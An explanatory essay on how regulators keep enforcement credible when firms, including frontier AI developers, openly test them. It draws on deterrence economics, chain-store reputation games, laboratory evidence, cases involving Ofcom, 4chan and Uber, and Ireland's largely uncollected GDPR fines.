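# Enforcement credibility when AI developers deliberately test regulators' resolve

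## What it means to test a regulator's resolve

In September 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, gave X Corp., which runs the social network X, an infringement notice for A$610,500, saying the company had not properly answered questions about child sexual abuse material on its platform. eSafety reported that X did not pay and instead asked a court to review the notice.

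Such episodes matter beyond the sum at stake because no regulator can watch every firm. Regulators rely on most firms obeying because they expect a breach to have consequences. *Enforcement credibility* is how far a firm expects a regulator to carry out the penalties and orders it threatens. Financial regulators have long worked with the same idea. In *Credible Deterrence In The Enforcement Of Securities Regulation* (2015), a guide from IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, deterrence is credible when a rational person decides against misconduct because the prospect of detection, investigation and punishment outweighs the benefit. A regulator can therefore have large powers on paper and little credibility. IOSCO's phrase "regulatory resolve" covers both strong powers and a commitment to using them.

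A *test of resolve* is an open breach or refusal from which a firm can learn whether the regulator will enforce. In *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how such tests worked on Cold War commitments by describing a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank and puts his feet in. If nobody objects, he stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Each step seems too small to punish, and each one that goes unpunished shows the child where the limit really lies. The definition doesn't depend on motive, because a firm that refuses an order for honest legal reasons learns as much about the regulator as one that refuses as a deliberate test, and so do its competitors.

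Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have only recently come under rules of this kind. Most of the evidence on how technology firms respond to enforcement comes from older rules on online content, personal data and competition.

### Four kinds of conduct that look alike

A regulator can often see only that a firm has not complied with a rule, which may have happened for at least four different reasons.

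In a *hidden violation*, the firm breaks the rule and conceals the breach, hoping to avoid detection. As long as the breach stays secret, the firm learns nothing about the regulator's willingness to act.

In a *good-faith legal dispute*, the firm believes that the rule does not apply to it, or that the regulator has exceeded its powers, and asks a court to decide. Meta, X and TikTok did this when they challenged demands from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, for data on their content moderation. They lost in autumn 2026 because they had not shown that the demands were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Losing is poor evidence that a firm acted in bad faith, and whether it obeys the ruling is a much better indication.

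In a *deliberate test case*, the firm breaks the rule openly because it wants a court or legislature to change it. Pollman (2018), in *Corporate Disobedience*, mentions a cereal maker that put health claims about fibre on its boxes in defiance of the regulations. Defenders of such conduct like to compare it with civil disobedience. Civil disobedients traditionally accept their punishment, so one test of the comparison is whether the firm does too. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy group, argued in *Corporate Crime Is Not Civil Disobedience* that a company that breaks the law and then runs from the consequences cannot claim the moral high ground. The group also doubted whether directors, who owe duties to shareholders, could lawfully plan to incur criminal penalties just to make a point.

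*Open defiance* is the remaining kind. The firm refuses, announces the refusal and carries on, to find out whether anyone will act.

Real cases mix these kinds, as in the dispute between Ofcom and the American message board 4chan. By March 2026 Ofcom had fined the site £520,000 under the UK's Online Safety Act, including £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, according to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines*. The site's lawyer, Preston Byrne, had already told the BBC that 4chan would not pay an earlier proposed fine, because "Ofcom's notices create no legal obligations in the United States". 4chan took this legal argument for its public refusal to court by suing Ofcom in Washington. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's remark that a company with no presence abroad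 could seek "the protection of American courts" against any attempt to enforce a judgment. Byrne describes the remark as *obiter dicta*, meaning the decision did not depend on it. 4chan's stated position is that Ofcom has no power over it, which is different from testing whether Ofcom will use its power, but other foreign websites can still learn from the outcome.

### Signs that help to tell them apart

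A firm that refuses publicly to comply isn't concealing its conduct, and its refusal raises the stakes for the regulator because other firms know about it. The firm's conduct during an appeal is better evidence of whether it is testing the regulator or only disputing the law. Some appeals are *suspensive*, meaning that the fine or order has no effect until the court rules, so a firm that withholds payment in the meantime is acting legally. A firm that ignores an order still in force, without asking the court to suspend it, is doing more than disputing the law.

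Repeated violations are the clearest sign that a company is testing a regulator's resolve once an authority has settled what the rule means. When the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft began, they could argue that taxi laws did not cover them. But Hughes recounts in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that Lyft and UberX, Uber's cheaper service, kept operating in Philadelphia in violation of an injunction, and that the two companies paid about $4 million in fines in Miami-Dade as a cost of doing business.

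Refusing a request that would be easy to meet is another possible sign that a company is testing the regulator. A company may refuse to rebuild its product because of the expense, but expense is a weak explanation when the regulator has only asked for information. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for lacking age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a legally binding information request. Such a failure can still have an innocent explanation. Staff may have mislaid the letter, or a firm that denies the regulator's authority altogether, as 4chan does, may think that any reply would concede that authority.

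Regulators usually cannot be certain whether a firm intends to test them. In a draft of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) concede that outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is breaking the law deliberately, partly because a motivated firm can often manufacture a legal grey area. Schelling saw the same difficulty between states, where the side that probes a commitment can pretend, when it meets resistance, that the trespass was accidental or unauthorised. Inside one company, lawyers may sincerely believe in an appeal that executives value mainly for the delay. Unless internal documents come to light, the only evidence is what the firm announces and what it does. If a regulator waits for proof of motive before acting, the firm learns in the meantime what it can get away with.

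### Growing first and changing the law later

One form of open challenge has its own literature. Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, gave that name to going into a business knowing that the law stands in the way and planning from the start to get it changed. Such a company doesn't ask permission and relies on a favourable reading of the rules. It grows as fast as it can, often at a loss, until it is "too big to ban". If the authorities move against it, it calls on its users for help.

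Uber's dispute with Virginia shows the sequence. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to cease all operations. Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him within days. The company also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later. Barry and Pollman observe that, for a company pursuing this strategy, a credible promise not to enforce a law is as good as an amendment to it. The strategy can therefore succeed without new legislation if the regulator backs down.

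Defenders of deliberate rule-breaking argue that some rules deserve to be defied. A restriction that gives large benefits to a few established firms and spreads its costs thinly over the public can survive for decades, because the firms lobby to keep it and hardly anyone else notices. New York City increased its taxi licences from roughly 12,000 to 13,000 in about 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. Kang (2024), in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, sees democratic value in a company defying an old rule, because elected officials must then decide in public whether to keep it, and voters get a say they would otherwise lack. Kang says this works only where the enforcer answers to voters, since a competitor with a right to sue will not care how popular the defendant is. Kang adds that the public may side with the rule, as it sometimes did against electric scooter companies.

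Barry and Pollman point out that popularity is also sometimes a poor guide. Customers may be glad to see a rule go when the harm it prevents falls on people in another jurisdiction, or when they lack the information to judge what they are giving up. Much of the harm that frontier AI safety rules are meant to prevent fits that description better than harm in the taxi trade does. Companies also want reforms that suit them. The New Jersey law that Tesla won, allowing it to sell cars directly to customers, applied in practice only to Tesla.

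Hughes goes further and argues that the strategy is presumptively wrong in a democracy. Every business relies on others to respect its legal property rights, including people who think those rights unjust. A business that flouts regulations its competitors obey fails to show them the same respect, because they have a legal right to compete on the terms the law has set. Hughes considers the duty to obey conclusive when reasonable people can defend the regulation in good faith, there is a democratic route to changing it, even a flawed one, and the business itself relies on substantial property rights. Hughes allows for breaking plainly unjust laws, such as those imposing racial segregation. The argument also does not cover a firm that sincerely and reasonably thinks the rule does not apply to it, at least until a court has ruled. Hughes notes that Dutch regulators held firm against UberPop,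 which used drivers without taxi licences, by declining to legalise it, and Uber eventually shut the service down.

### Where a firm can stall

Enforcement usually begins with an information request, which the firm can ignore, answer in part, or challenge in court over its scope. In the investigation that follows, the firm can contest access to evidence. IOSCO describes how the Australian securities regulator had to litigate over an internal report that a company called legally privileged, although the company had already handed over copies without objection. Some public bodies cannot go beyond investigation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI systems, but only the European Union's AI Office can act on what it finds. An AI developer that refuses to cooperate with one of the others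 faces no sanction from the evaluators themselves.

The regulator then reaches a *decision*, often issuing a provisional version first so that the firm can respond. Long replies, objections to jurisdiction and offers of partial change all take time, and IOSCO warns that enforcement loses its effect once people regard the misconduct as history. The decision leads to a *sanction*, which a firm may be able to wait out. In 2025 Ofcom attached a daily penalty to one of its decisions against 4chan and capped it at 60 days, which it considered proportionate to the breach. According to Ofcom, the penalty stopped at its maximum of £6,000, so further days of non-compliance added nothing to it.

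An *appeal* can stop the process for years if it suspends the decision being appealed. At the next stage, *collection*, a firm with no assets in the country may do nothing. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October 2026 that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), which relays an account of her evidence from the political website Guido Fawkes, reports that firms had by then paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025.

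*Compliance*, the change in conduct the rule was meant to produce, is separate from payment. On the same account, four of the sites that Ofcom fined had blocked British visitors and three were still running unchanged. The pornography provider that Ofcom fined in September 2026 did introduce age checks. Blocking British visitors stops the breach, but a site can reopen to them at any time and faces little consequence for leaving the fine unpaid. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) explained that Ofcom cannot obtain a court order to restrict a site for non-payment alone once the site complies, and suggested changing the law on that point.

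### Kinds of sanction

Sanctions differ in how much they depend on the firm's cooperation. A regulator can collect a fine only if the firm is willing to pay or has assets within reach, so the fine's effect depends on how likely and how soon collection is, as well as on its size. A *periodic penalty* accrues for each day or week of continued non-compliance. *Arms and Influence* distinguishes deterring people, which means threatening punishment if they act, from compelling them, which Schelling argued often means punishing them until they act. A one-off fine punishes a past breach and discourages the next, while a periodic penalty is meant to compel compliance and loses its force once the total stops rising.

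Regulators can also order a firm to change its conduct. An *interim measure* is a binding order made before the final decision, to prevent harm in the meantime. These orders can be hard to obtain. To get one restricting a site, Ofcom must show that a breach is likely, and Griffiths wrote that this takes evidence close to what a full order would need. Financial regulators can also recover the profits of misconduct or ban individuals from the industry, and the law allows imprisonment in the most serious cases.

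A *market-access sanction* restricts, blocks or withdraws a product in a jurisdiction. Italy's securities regulator, for example, can order internet providers to block an unauthorised investment website, including a foreign one. Because the providers carry out the order, it works against a firm that would ignore a fine. Users also lose the service, however, and a company that has grown as Uber did will have many users ready to complain to their representatives.

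## Deterrence theory and the reputation game

IOSCO's definition of credible deterrence assumes that people weigh the benefit of misconduct against the prospect of punishment. The economist Becker (1974) built a theory of law enforcement on that comparison in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect it to leave them better off than other uses of their time and money. In his theory, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. When they consider enforcement, they weigh the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment. A firm that cares only about expected profit therefore complies when the gain from a breach is smaller than the punishment multiplied by its probability.

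### When defiance pays

A thief may hope that nobody finds out. A firm that openly defies a regulator has given up that hope, but a court may still annul its fine, or the regulator may fail to collect. The firm also keeps its gains while the case goes on and pays, if at all, only at the end. With delay and collection added to Becker's comparison, defiance pays when

g × T > q × F × e^(−rT)

Here g is the firm's monthly gain from the breach, T is the time until payment, F is the fine, and q is the chance that the fine survives appeal and the regulator collects it. The firm's annual discount rate, r, reflects how much it prefers paying later to paying now. T is measured in months on the left and in years in the exponent, because r is an annual rate. The right-hand side is the *expected penalty*.

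A hypothetical firm gains €10 million a month from a breach and expects the case to last 36 months. It faces a fine of €200 million, thinks there is a 50% chance it will ever pay, and discounts the future at 10% a year. By the time the case ends, it has gained €360 million. The expected fine is €100 million, or about €74 million in today's money after three years' delay. Defiance therefore brings in nearly five times its expected cost. The formula slightly overstates the benefit of defiance because it doesn't discount the monthly gains, but discounting them only lowers the €360 million to about €311 million.

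The table gives the result of changing one input at a time, in millions of euros.

| Change to the example | Gain | Expected penalty | Advantage of defiance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 74 | 286 |
| Case lasts 18 months, not 36 | 180 | 86 | 94 |
| Monthly gain is €5 million, not €10 million | 180 | 74 | 106 |
| Fine is €400 million, not €200 million | 360 | 148 | 212 |
| Payment is certain, not an even chance | 360 | 148 | 212 |
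| Firm does not discount the future | 360 | 100 | 260 |

The length of the case has the largest effect because a shorter case both reduces the developer's gain and raises the present value of the fine. Defiance is unprofitable if the case lasts less than about nine months. If it takes three years, the fine would have to be about €972 million to deter defiance, or €486 million if payment were certain. The discount rate has the smallest effect, so a law that charges interest on unpaid fines does little to help here.

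The example depends on a fine that stays the same however long the breach lasts. If the regulator ties the fine to the firm's gain, the firm has much less reason to delay. But with an even chance of payment after three years, the fine has to be 2.7 times the gain, so one that only took back the profit would leave the firm well ahead. A periodic penalty also grows with the length of the breach. With the same odds and payment at the end, it would need to be about €27 million a month, and a cap like Ofcom's in the 4chan case would turn it back into a fixed sum.

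The formula leaves out legal fees, lost customers and private lawsuits, which make defiance more expensive, and the chance that the authorities give up, as Virginia did with Uber, which makes it more attractive. A firm that expects to win its appeal will also estimate a much lower q than the regulator does, so the two can disagree about whether a threat deters without either bluffing.

In the table, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of having to pay it, because the hypothetical firm is indifferent to risk. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of punishment deters more than its severity, and showed that this is true only for offenders who like taking risks. Data on seven American felonies fitted the belief, but they cover crimes such as robbery and burglary, and companies may weigh risk differently. For offenders who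 are indifferent to risk, Becker concluded that the state saves money by convicting very few and punishing them very harshly, which is awkward for regulators.

Open defiance undermines the advice to punish rarely but heavily. Legislatures usually cap fines, so a regulator cannot make up for acting rarely by fining more. If it leaves most open breaches unpunished, every other firm can see that too. Becker's model assumes that each offender responds to a given probability of conviction, but firms that watch one another's cases estimate that probability from what happened to the last firm.

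### The chain-store paradox

Economists first studied that kind of learning in Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974), a working paper that became a journal article in 1978. The paper describes a chain store that faces one potential competitor after another. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market after seeing how the chain treated the earlier ones. The chain can share the market with an entrant or fight a price war that costs both of them money. The paper was the starting point for *reputation games*, models in which the response to one challenger changes what later challengers expect.

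A regulator can take the chain's place. Each firm in turn either complies with a rule or openly breaches it, and the regulator then tolerates or sanctions any breach. The payoffs come from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). A firm gets 0 if it complies, *b* if the regulator tolerates its breach, and *b* − 1 if the regulator sanctions it. Since *b* lies between 0 and 1, a firm that foresees a sanction prefers to comply. The regulator gets *a*, which is greater than 1, when a firm complies, 0 when it tolerates a breach, and −1 when it sanctions one, because cases use up staff and money.

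Selten's argument implies that the regulator gains nothing by making an example of the first few offenders, contrary to common sense. The argument starts from the last firm. When that firm breaches, nobody is left to deter, so the regulator avoids the expense of a sanction and tolerates the breach. The last firm foresees this and breaches. Since nothing the regulator does to the second-last firm will affect the last one, it has no reason to sanction the second-last firm either, and that firm also foresees this and breaches. The same reasoning applies back to the first firm, so every firm breaches and the regulator never acts. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a long record of fighting would not change this, because the next challenger is certain that the incumbent will choose the least expensive response.

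Selten called this a paradox because well-informed people would not play that way, and suggested that the limits of human rationality explained it. He also warned against reading the story as "a model of a real situation", and the same caution applies when a regulator takes the chain store's place.

### How a small doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson resolved the paradox while still assuming rational players. They supposed that firms put some probability, p, on the regulator being *strong*, meaning that it would rather sanction a breach than tolerate it even if no other firm were watching. A regulator with the payoffs above is *weak*. Only the regulator knows its type.

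When one firm is left, a strong regulator sanctions a breach and a weak one tolerates it. A breach is therefore worth p × (b − 1) + (1 − p) × b to the firm, which simplifies to b − p. Complying is worth 0, so the firm breaches if p is below b.

With two firms left, a weak regulator has a reason to bluff. If p is above b, it sanctions any breach for certain, so the earlier firm complies. If p is below b, it must randomize. If the last firm's estimate stayed below b after a sanction, that firm would breach anyway and the bluff would be wasted. If the estimate rose above b, the last firm would comply, so every weak regulator would bluff. But then every regulator would sanction, and the last firm would have no reason to raise its estimate. The weak regulator therefore bluffs just often enough to raise the estimate to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a sanction is p divided by the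 total probability of a sanction, so that probability must be p/b. The earlier firm expects b − p/b from a breach, which is positive only if p is below b².

Each additional firm multiplies the threshold by b. With n firms left, the firm whose turn it is breaches if p is below b^n and complies if p is above it. Kreps and Wilson give this rule for the same payoffs. With b = 0.5 and ten firms left, the threshold is 0.5^10, or one in 1,024. Kreps and Wilson remark that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a strong incumbent keeps challengers out while more than ten rounds remain.

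The threshold depends heavily on how tempting the breach is.

| Firms left | Threshold if b = 0.5 | Threshold if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

In these units the sanction costs the firm 1, so b is the gain from a breach divided by the sanction. In the worked example the gain was €360 million and the fine, if paid, was worth €148 million in today's money, so b was about 2.4. A firm with b above 1 breaches even when it is certain of a sanction, so a reputation for enforcement can deter a firm only if the sanction is larger than the gain.

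### Early enforcement and visible retreats

In Kreps and Wilson's example, firms start with a one-in-ten estimate that the incumbent (here, the regulator) is strong, and b is 0.5. Each firm complies while at least four remain, because 0.1 is greater than 0.5^4. With ten firms, a weak regulator can therefore expect the first seven to comply without having to sanction anyone. If one of the early firms breached by mistake, tolerating it would spare the regulator a loss of 1 but lose the compliance of up to six others, so even a regulator that dislikes sanctioning would do better to sanction.

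A weak regulator's bluff becomes less effective as fewer firms remain. With three firms left, the next firm sees a 10% chance that the regulator is strong. This is below the deterrence threshold of 0.5^3, or 12.5%, so the firm breaches. A weak regulator sanctions it one time in three. Including the chance that the regulator is strong, the firm faces a 40% chance of a sanction, which is too low to deter it. If the regulator does sanction it, the following firm raises its estimate that the regulator is strong from 10% to 25%.

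Retreat has a much sharper effect because a strong regulator never tolerates a breach. One visible retreat therefore proves that the regulator is weak, and every later firm breaches. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, too, one failure to fight ends the reputation, and the incumbent gains nothing from fighting afterwards. Kreps and Wilson admit that they made reputations fragile by assumption, and that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more easily it breaks. But their early-round result doesn't need this much fragility. The weak incumbent will fight as long as it would lose more in later challenges by backing down than it loses by fighting now.

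A regulator that cares little about the future will not make this investment. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a weak incumbent gives way to the first challenger if it values the next round at less than 1/(a + 1) of the present one. If a firm's compliance is worth twice the cost of a case, that fraction is one third. An agency head whose term ends before the next case, or a regulator whose cases come years apart, could easily fall below it. Milgrom and Roberts found that a reputation is worth more when its owner can use it more often and with less delay. A frontier AI regulator oversees only a handful of companies, but repeated decisions by the same developer also count as rounds, because Kreps and Wilson's one-sided game has the same outcome whether ten challengers act once or one challenger acts ten times.

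Milgrom and Roberts also explain why tests happen. In their model, potential entrants see a small chance that the incumbent always fights and a small chance that it never does. The possibility that it never fights encourages some entrant to challenge it early. The first fight rules out that possibility, and challenges become rarer. They also set an upper limit on how many challenges an incumbent that always fights must face. Applied to a regulator, suppose that obeying the rule is worth at least three quarters of what a firm would get from an unpunished breach, and that a sanction wipes out the breach's value. If firms initially see about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the regulator always enforces, a regulator that does will face at most four breaches. If they initially see a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is nine.

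Reputation can matter even when every firm knows that the regulator is weak. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that this holds as long as each challenger is unsure whether the others know. An underfunded regulator may therefore still enforce to appear strong, and a firm that has seen its budget may still comply because it expects the regulator to enforce in order to deter firms that may know less.

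### Firms that fight every case

Companies have reputations to protect as well. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the incumbent (here the regulator) is also unsure whether the challenger (the company) is strong, meaning that it gains from a breach even when sanctioned. A company that complies once reveals that it is weak, as does a regulator that tolerates a breach once. Neither wants to give in first, so the game becomes a war of attrition in which both sides lose money while it lasts.

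Their arithmetic shows why two weak players can litigate for years, each hoping that the other is about to stop. Suppose that five years remain, that the regulator loses 1 for each year of fighting, and that each year of compliance would be worth 2 to it. The company's surrender would then be worth 10 to the regulator, so a 10% yearly chance of surrender is enough to keep a weak regulator in the fight. If b is 0.5, the company loses 0.5 a year while the sanctions continue and would gain 2.5 if the regulator gave up, so it holds out as long as it sees at least a 20% yearly chance of that.

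This behaviour depends on both sides expecting to meet again. Kreps and Wilson note that a challenger who plays only once has little reason to pretend, so a company that will deal with the same regulator for decades has more reason to contest a minor information request than one that will deal with it only briefly.

A multinational company can also take the chain store's place. National regulators decide one after another whether to open a case, and the company decides each time whether to settle or litigate. If regulators think the company might litigate everything on principle, a company that would rather settle has a reason to fight the early cases, because settling would encourage the next regulator to open one. The threshold is the same as before, so with b = 0.5 and ten regulators still to decide, a suspicion of one in a thousand that the company always litigates would be enough to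 deter the next one. The model exaggerates the effect, since regulators do open cases against litigious companies. Many have a legal duty to act, and their officials care about the public as well as the agency's budget. The model probably fits a small agency with one team of litigators better than it fits the European Commission.

### Laboratory and field evidence

Economists have tested these predictions by paying volunteers to play the games. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, used a similar lending game, in which a borrower who would rather keep the money has a reason to repay early loans to look trustworthy. After much practice, borrowers behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but they kept repaying for longer than it predicts. The theory could explain this if lenders assumed a 17% chance that a borrower was honest by preference,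 in addition to the probability the experimenters had set. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, then changed the borrowers' payoffs in a version of the same game. Borrowers responded consistently, but in the opposite direction to the prediction, and a similar assumption about lenders' beliefs could not explain it.

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, ran the chain-store game with a monopolist facing a different entrant in each of eight periods. Weak monopolists often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had made no monopolist strong. However, the researchers rejected several of Kreps and Wilson's more detailed predictions. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) objected that the results carry over poorly outside the laboratory because the players had so few options.

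*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports the experiment closest to a regulator's situation. Students at Princeton University played defenders or challengers, with four challengers per defender in some sessions and eight in others. One defender in three was committed to fighting, and challengers knew these odds but not which defenders were committed. An uncommitted defender earned 160 points for backing down, 70 for fighting and 300 if the challenger stayed away. In theory, uncommitted defenders in the eight-challenger game would fight any of the first three challengers who entered, and these challengers, foreseeing this, would stay away.

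Most first challengers entered anyway, and more than half of the weak defenders backed down against them. Reputation still affected later play, since challengers who had seen a defender back down were much more likely to enter. Defenders who fought in the first round earned less in that round but more in the later ones. In a one-round version, weak defenders fought only 8% of the time, so those who fought in the longer games were probably building a reputation rather than fighting for its own sake. Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build one, and several explained that backing down gave the most points, which was true only for the current round. With practice, weak defenders learned to fight earlier, but first challengers kept entering at about the same rate.

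Students playing for $18 to $30 are very different from a company's board, and Tingley and Walter acknowledge the same limit for heads of state. The pattern is still useful to a new regulator. Firms may well test the regulator in its first cases however determined it is, so an early challenge is weak evidence that its threats have failed. Tingley and Walter suggest that some challengers may have entered to find out the defender's type for the benefit of later challengers. Others resented a game that seemed to favour defenders. Companies that dislike a law as a whole may have similar reasons for challenging it.

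Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Genesove and Mullin (2015), in *Predation and its rate of return*, studied the price wars that the American Sugar Refining Company fought after two episodes of entry between 1887 and 1914. They concluded that the price wars worked by strengthening the company's reputation as a willing predator. The clearest benefit was cheaper buyouts of rivals. Any effect on competitors' later expansion was less certain. The company fought only when the cost was relatively low. If regulators likewise bring only low-cost cases, a record of easy victories will not persuade a large company that they would challenge it.

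### Commitment and the enforcement pyramid

A weak regulator can also make its threats believable by giving up the option of backing down. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* was the small Allied garrison in West Berlin. It could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack would have killed so many American soldiers that the United States could hardly have stayed out of the war. A regulator is similarly bound when it sets a date after which penalties accrue automatically, or when a legislature lets private parties sue over the same breach. The regulator loses flexibility and may have to pursue a case it would rather drop. If a public deadline passes without consequence, a delay that few people would have noticed also becomes a visible retreat.

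Schelling argued that a country's commitments depend on one another because others use its conduct in one place to predict what it will do elsewhere. Kreps and Wilson give a reason why an incomplete commitment can still work. An incumbent that faces repeated challenges only has to make fighting possible and raise the probability that challengers assign to it, without making it the best choice in each case. A regulator could do this by hiring trial lawyers before it has any trials.

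In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite propose that regulators escalate through an *enforcement pyramid*. Persuasion is at the base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and licence revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up while the firm refuses to cooperate and comes back down when it complies. Most cases end near the base because firms know that harsher penalties would follow. This approach takes fewer resources than punishing every breach, and it preserves the goodwill of firms that broke a rule by mistake.

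The pyramid can be reconciled with the chain-store game, in which a single act of leniency reveals weakness, if firms can see that a warning is one step in a sequence. The regulator must therefore escalate reliably, since a firm that has ignored one warning and heard nothing more has good reason to ignore the next. The size of the steps also matters. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic cannot credibly threaten to use it against ordinary offences. A firm that faces a modest fine, with nothing above it except a nationwide ban, may refuse to pay because it doubts that the regulator would impose the ban.

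### Where real regulators differ from the model

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the incumbent's preferences never change. Regulators, however, get new leaders, budgets and governments, and each change gives firms a reason to test them again. A retreat therefore does less damage than in the model, because a new head can start afresh, but a reputation for toughness also does not last. Tingley and Walter mention that repeated fights may wear down a tough defender's resolve, a possibility their experiment left out. Milgrom and Roberts argue that a firm's decisions, which many people make together, need not follow any one set of preferences. This is at least as true of a public agency whose lawyers, economists and board members disagree.

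A multinational company also faces many regulators at once. It can infer little about one regulator from another's behaviour unless the two share laws, staff or political leaders. But the company is the same everywhere, and a regulator in one country can see how it behaved in another. A company's reputation may therefore carry across borders more easily than a regulator's.

In the model, every firm sees each breach and how it ended. In practice, regulators issue private warnings, settle confidentially and stay silent for long periods, and a firm cannot tell whether a silent regulator is tolerating a breach or still collecting evidence. Even a published sanction is ambiguous. Ofcom has reportedly collected only a small share of its Online Safety Act fines, so it looks much more active to a company that counts announcements than to one that counts payments. How later firms react may depend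 on which of these the press reports, and field studies of fines and publicity are relevant to that question.

Firms in the model also know exactly what counts as a breach. When a rule is unclear, a regulator that drops a case may have been persuaded by the firm's argument, and one that loses in court may have been right to bring the case. Other firms may mistake either outcome for surrender, which gives the regulator an unhealthy incentive to pursue weak cases to avoid looking weak. A strong incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's game fights every entrant, but a good regulator has to be able to concede when a firm has the better argument. If the regulator publishes its reasons for closing a case, other firms can more easily tell whether it changed its mind about the law or lost its nerve.

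Kreps and Wilson themselves suspected that a theorist could make a game of this kind produce almost any outcome by choosing the right small initial doubt, and they saw nothing in game theory to guide the choice. Milgrom and Roberts show that even without such doubt, when there is no last challenger, the incumbent may fight everyone, fight nobody or follow many patterns in between, and each can be an equilibrium. The model therefore explains how a reputation for enforcement could deter firms, but it cannot show how much a given regulator's reputation actually deters them.

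Finally, the chain store answers to nobody, whereas a regulator may answer to politicians. If a firm expects a politician to step in, as one did for Uber in Virginia, the politician's resolve matters more to it than the regulator's, and the regulator's past sanctions will do little to discourage it. Pressure can also come from abroad, as it did on the European Commission over its decision against X. An independent regulator is better protected against both, but a firm can test its independence too.

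## Ireland's data protection fines and the money not collected

The Data Protection Commission (DPC), Ireland's privacy regulator, publishes the status of every fine it has imposed under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. A firm weighing defiance can use this record to estimate how long a case will last and whether it will ever have to pay. By April 2026 the DPC had imposed about €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million.

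### Why so many cases go to Dublin

The GDPR has applied since May 2018. Under Article 83, a regulator can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for failings such as poor security or record-keeping. The ceiling rises to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the law's basic principles, people's rights over their data, or the rules on sending data outside Europe. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, 4% is €4 billion, roughly the total of all fines on the Irish list in April 2026.

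A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main European base. Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn all have theirs in Ireland, so the DPC is their *lead supervisory authority*. (A company with no European base, such as Clearview AI, has no lead authority and can face a separate fine in each country.)

In these cases, the DPC sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned. If they disagree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, settles the dispute. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026), this happened with Meta's messaging service WhatsApp. The board found infringements and required the DPC to change its proposed measures, including the size of the fines, which came to €225 million in the final decision.

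### Who has paid

The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* page listed 35 entries in April 2026. Sorting them by type of organisation gives two very different records.

| Organisations | Imposed | Collected | Share collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (with WhatsApp), TikTok, LinkedIn and Twitter | €4,034.95 million | €17.45 million | 0.4% |
| All others | €3.30 million | €2.63 million | 80% |
| Total | €4,038.25 million | €20.08 million | 0.5% |

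Public bodies paid 11 of the 21 collected fines, including three paid by Tusla, the state's child and family agency. The other payers include Bank of Ireland, a credit union and a courier company. Apart from a €17 million fine on Meta, no collected fine was larger than €750,000.

Eleven fines on Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn, worth €4,017.5 million in total, were under appeal. Size alone doesn't explain which fines the companies appealed, since Meta paid a €17 million fine while WhatsApp appealed one of €5.5 million. The DPC also listed a €550,000 fine on Ireland's Department of Social Protection as under appeal and still to be confirmed.

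On 21 September 2026 the Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over its handling of users' location data between 2018 and 2020, in an inquiry it had opened in February 2020. The DPC had now imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026), so the collected share had slipped to about 0.4%. By 9 November Google had challenged the fine in court (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). A week later the dating app Tinder was contesting an €11 million fine from October (The Irish Times, *Tinder challenges €11m DPC fine in High Court*, 2026).

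### How an appeal stops collection

Under Irish law, a DPC fine is not payable until a court confirms it. Even if the organisation accepts the decision, the DPC must apply to the Circuit Court for confirmation. The DPC then issues a payment notice, and the organisation has 28 days to pay in full. The money goes to the Irish treasury.

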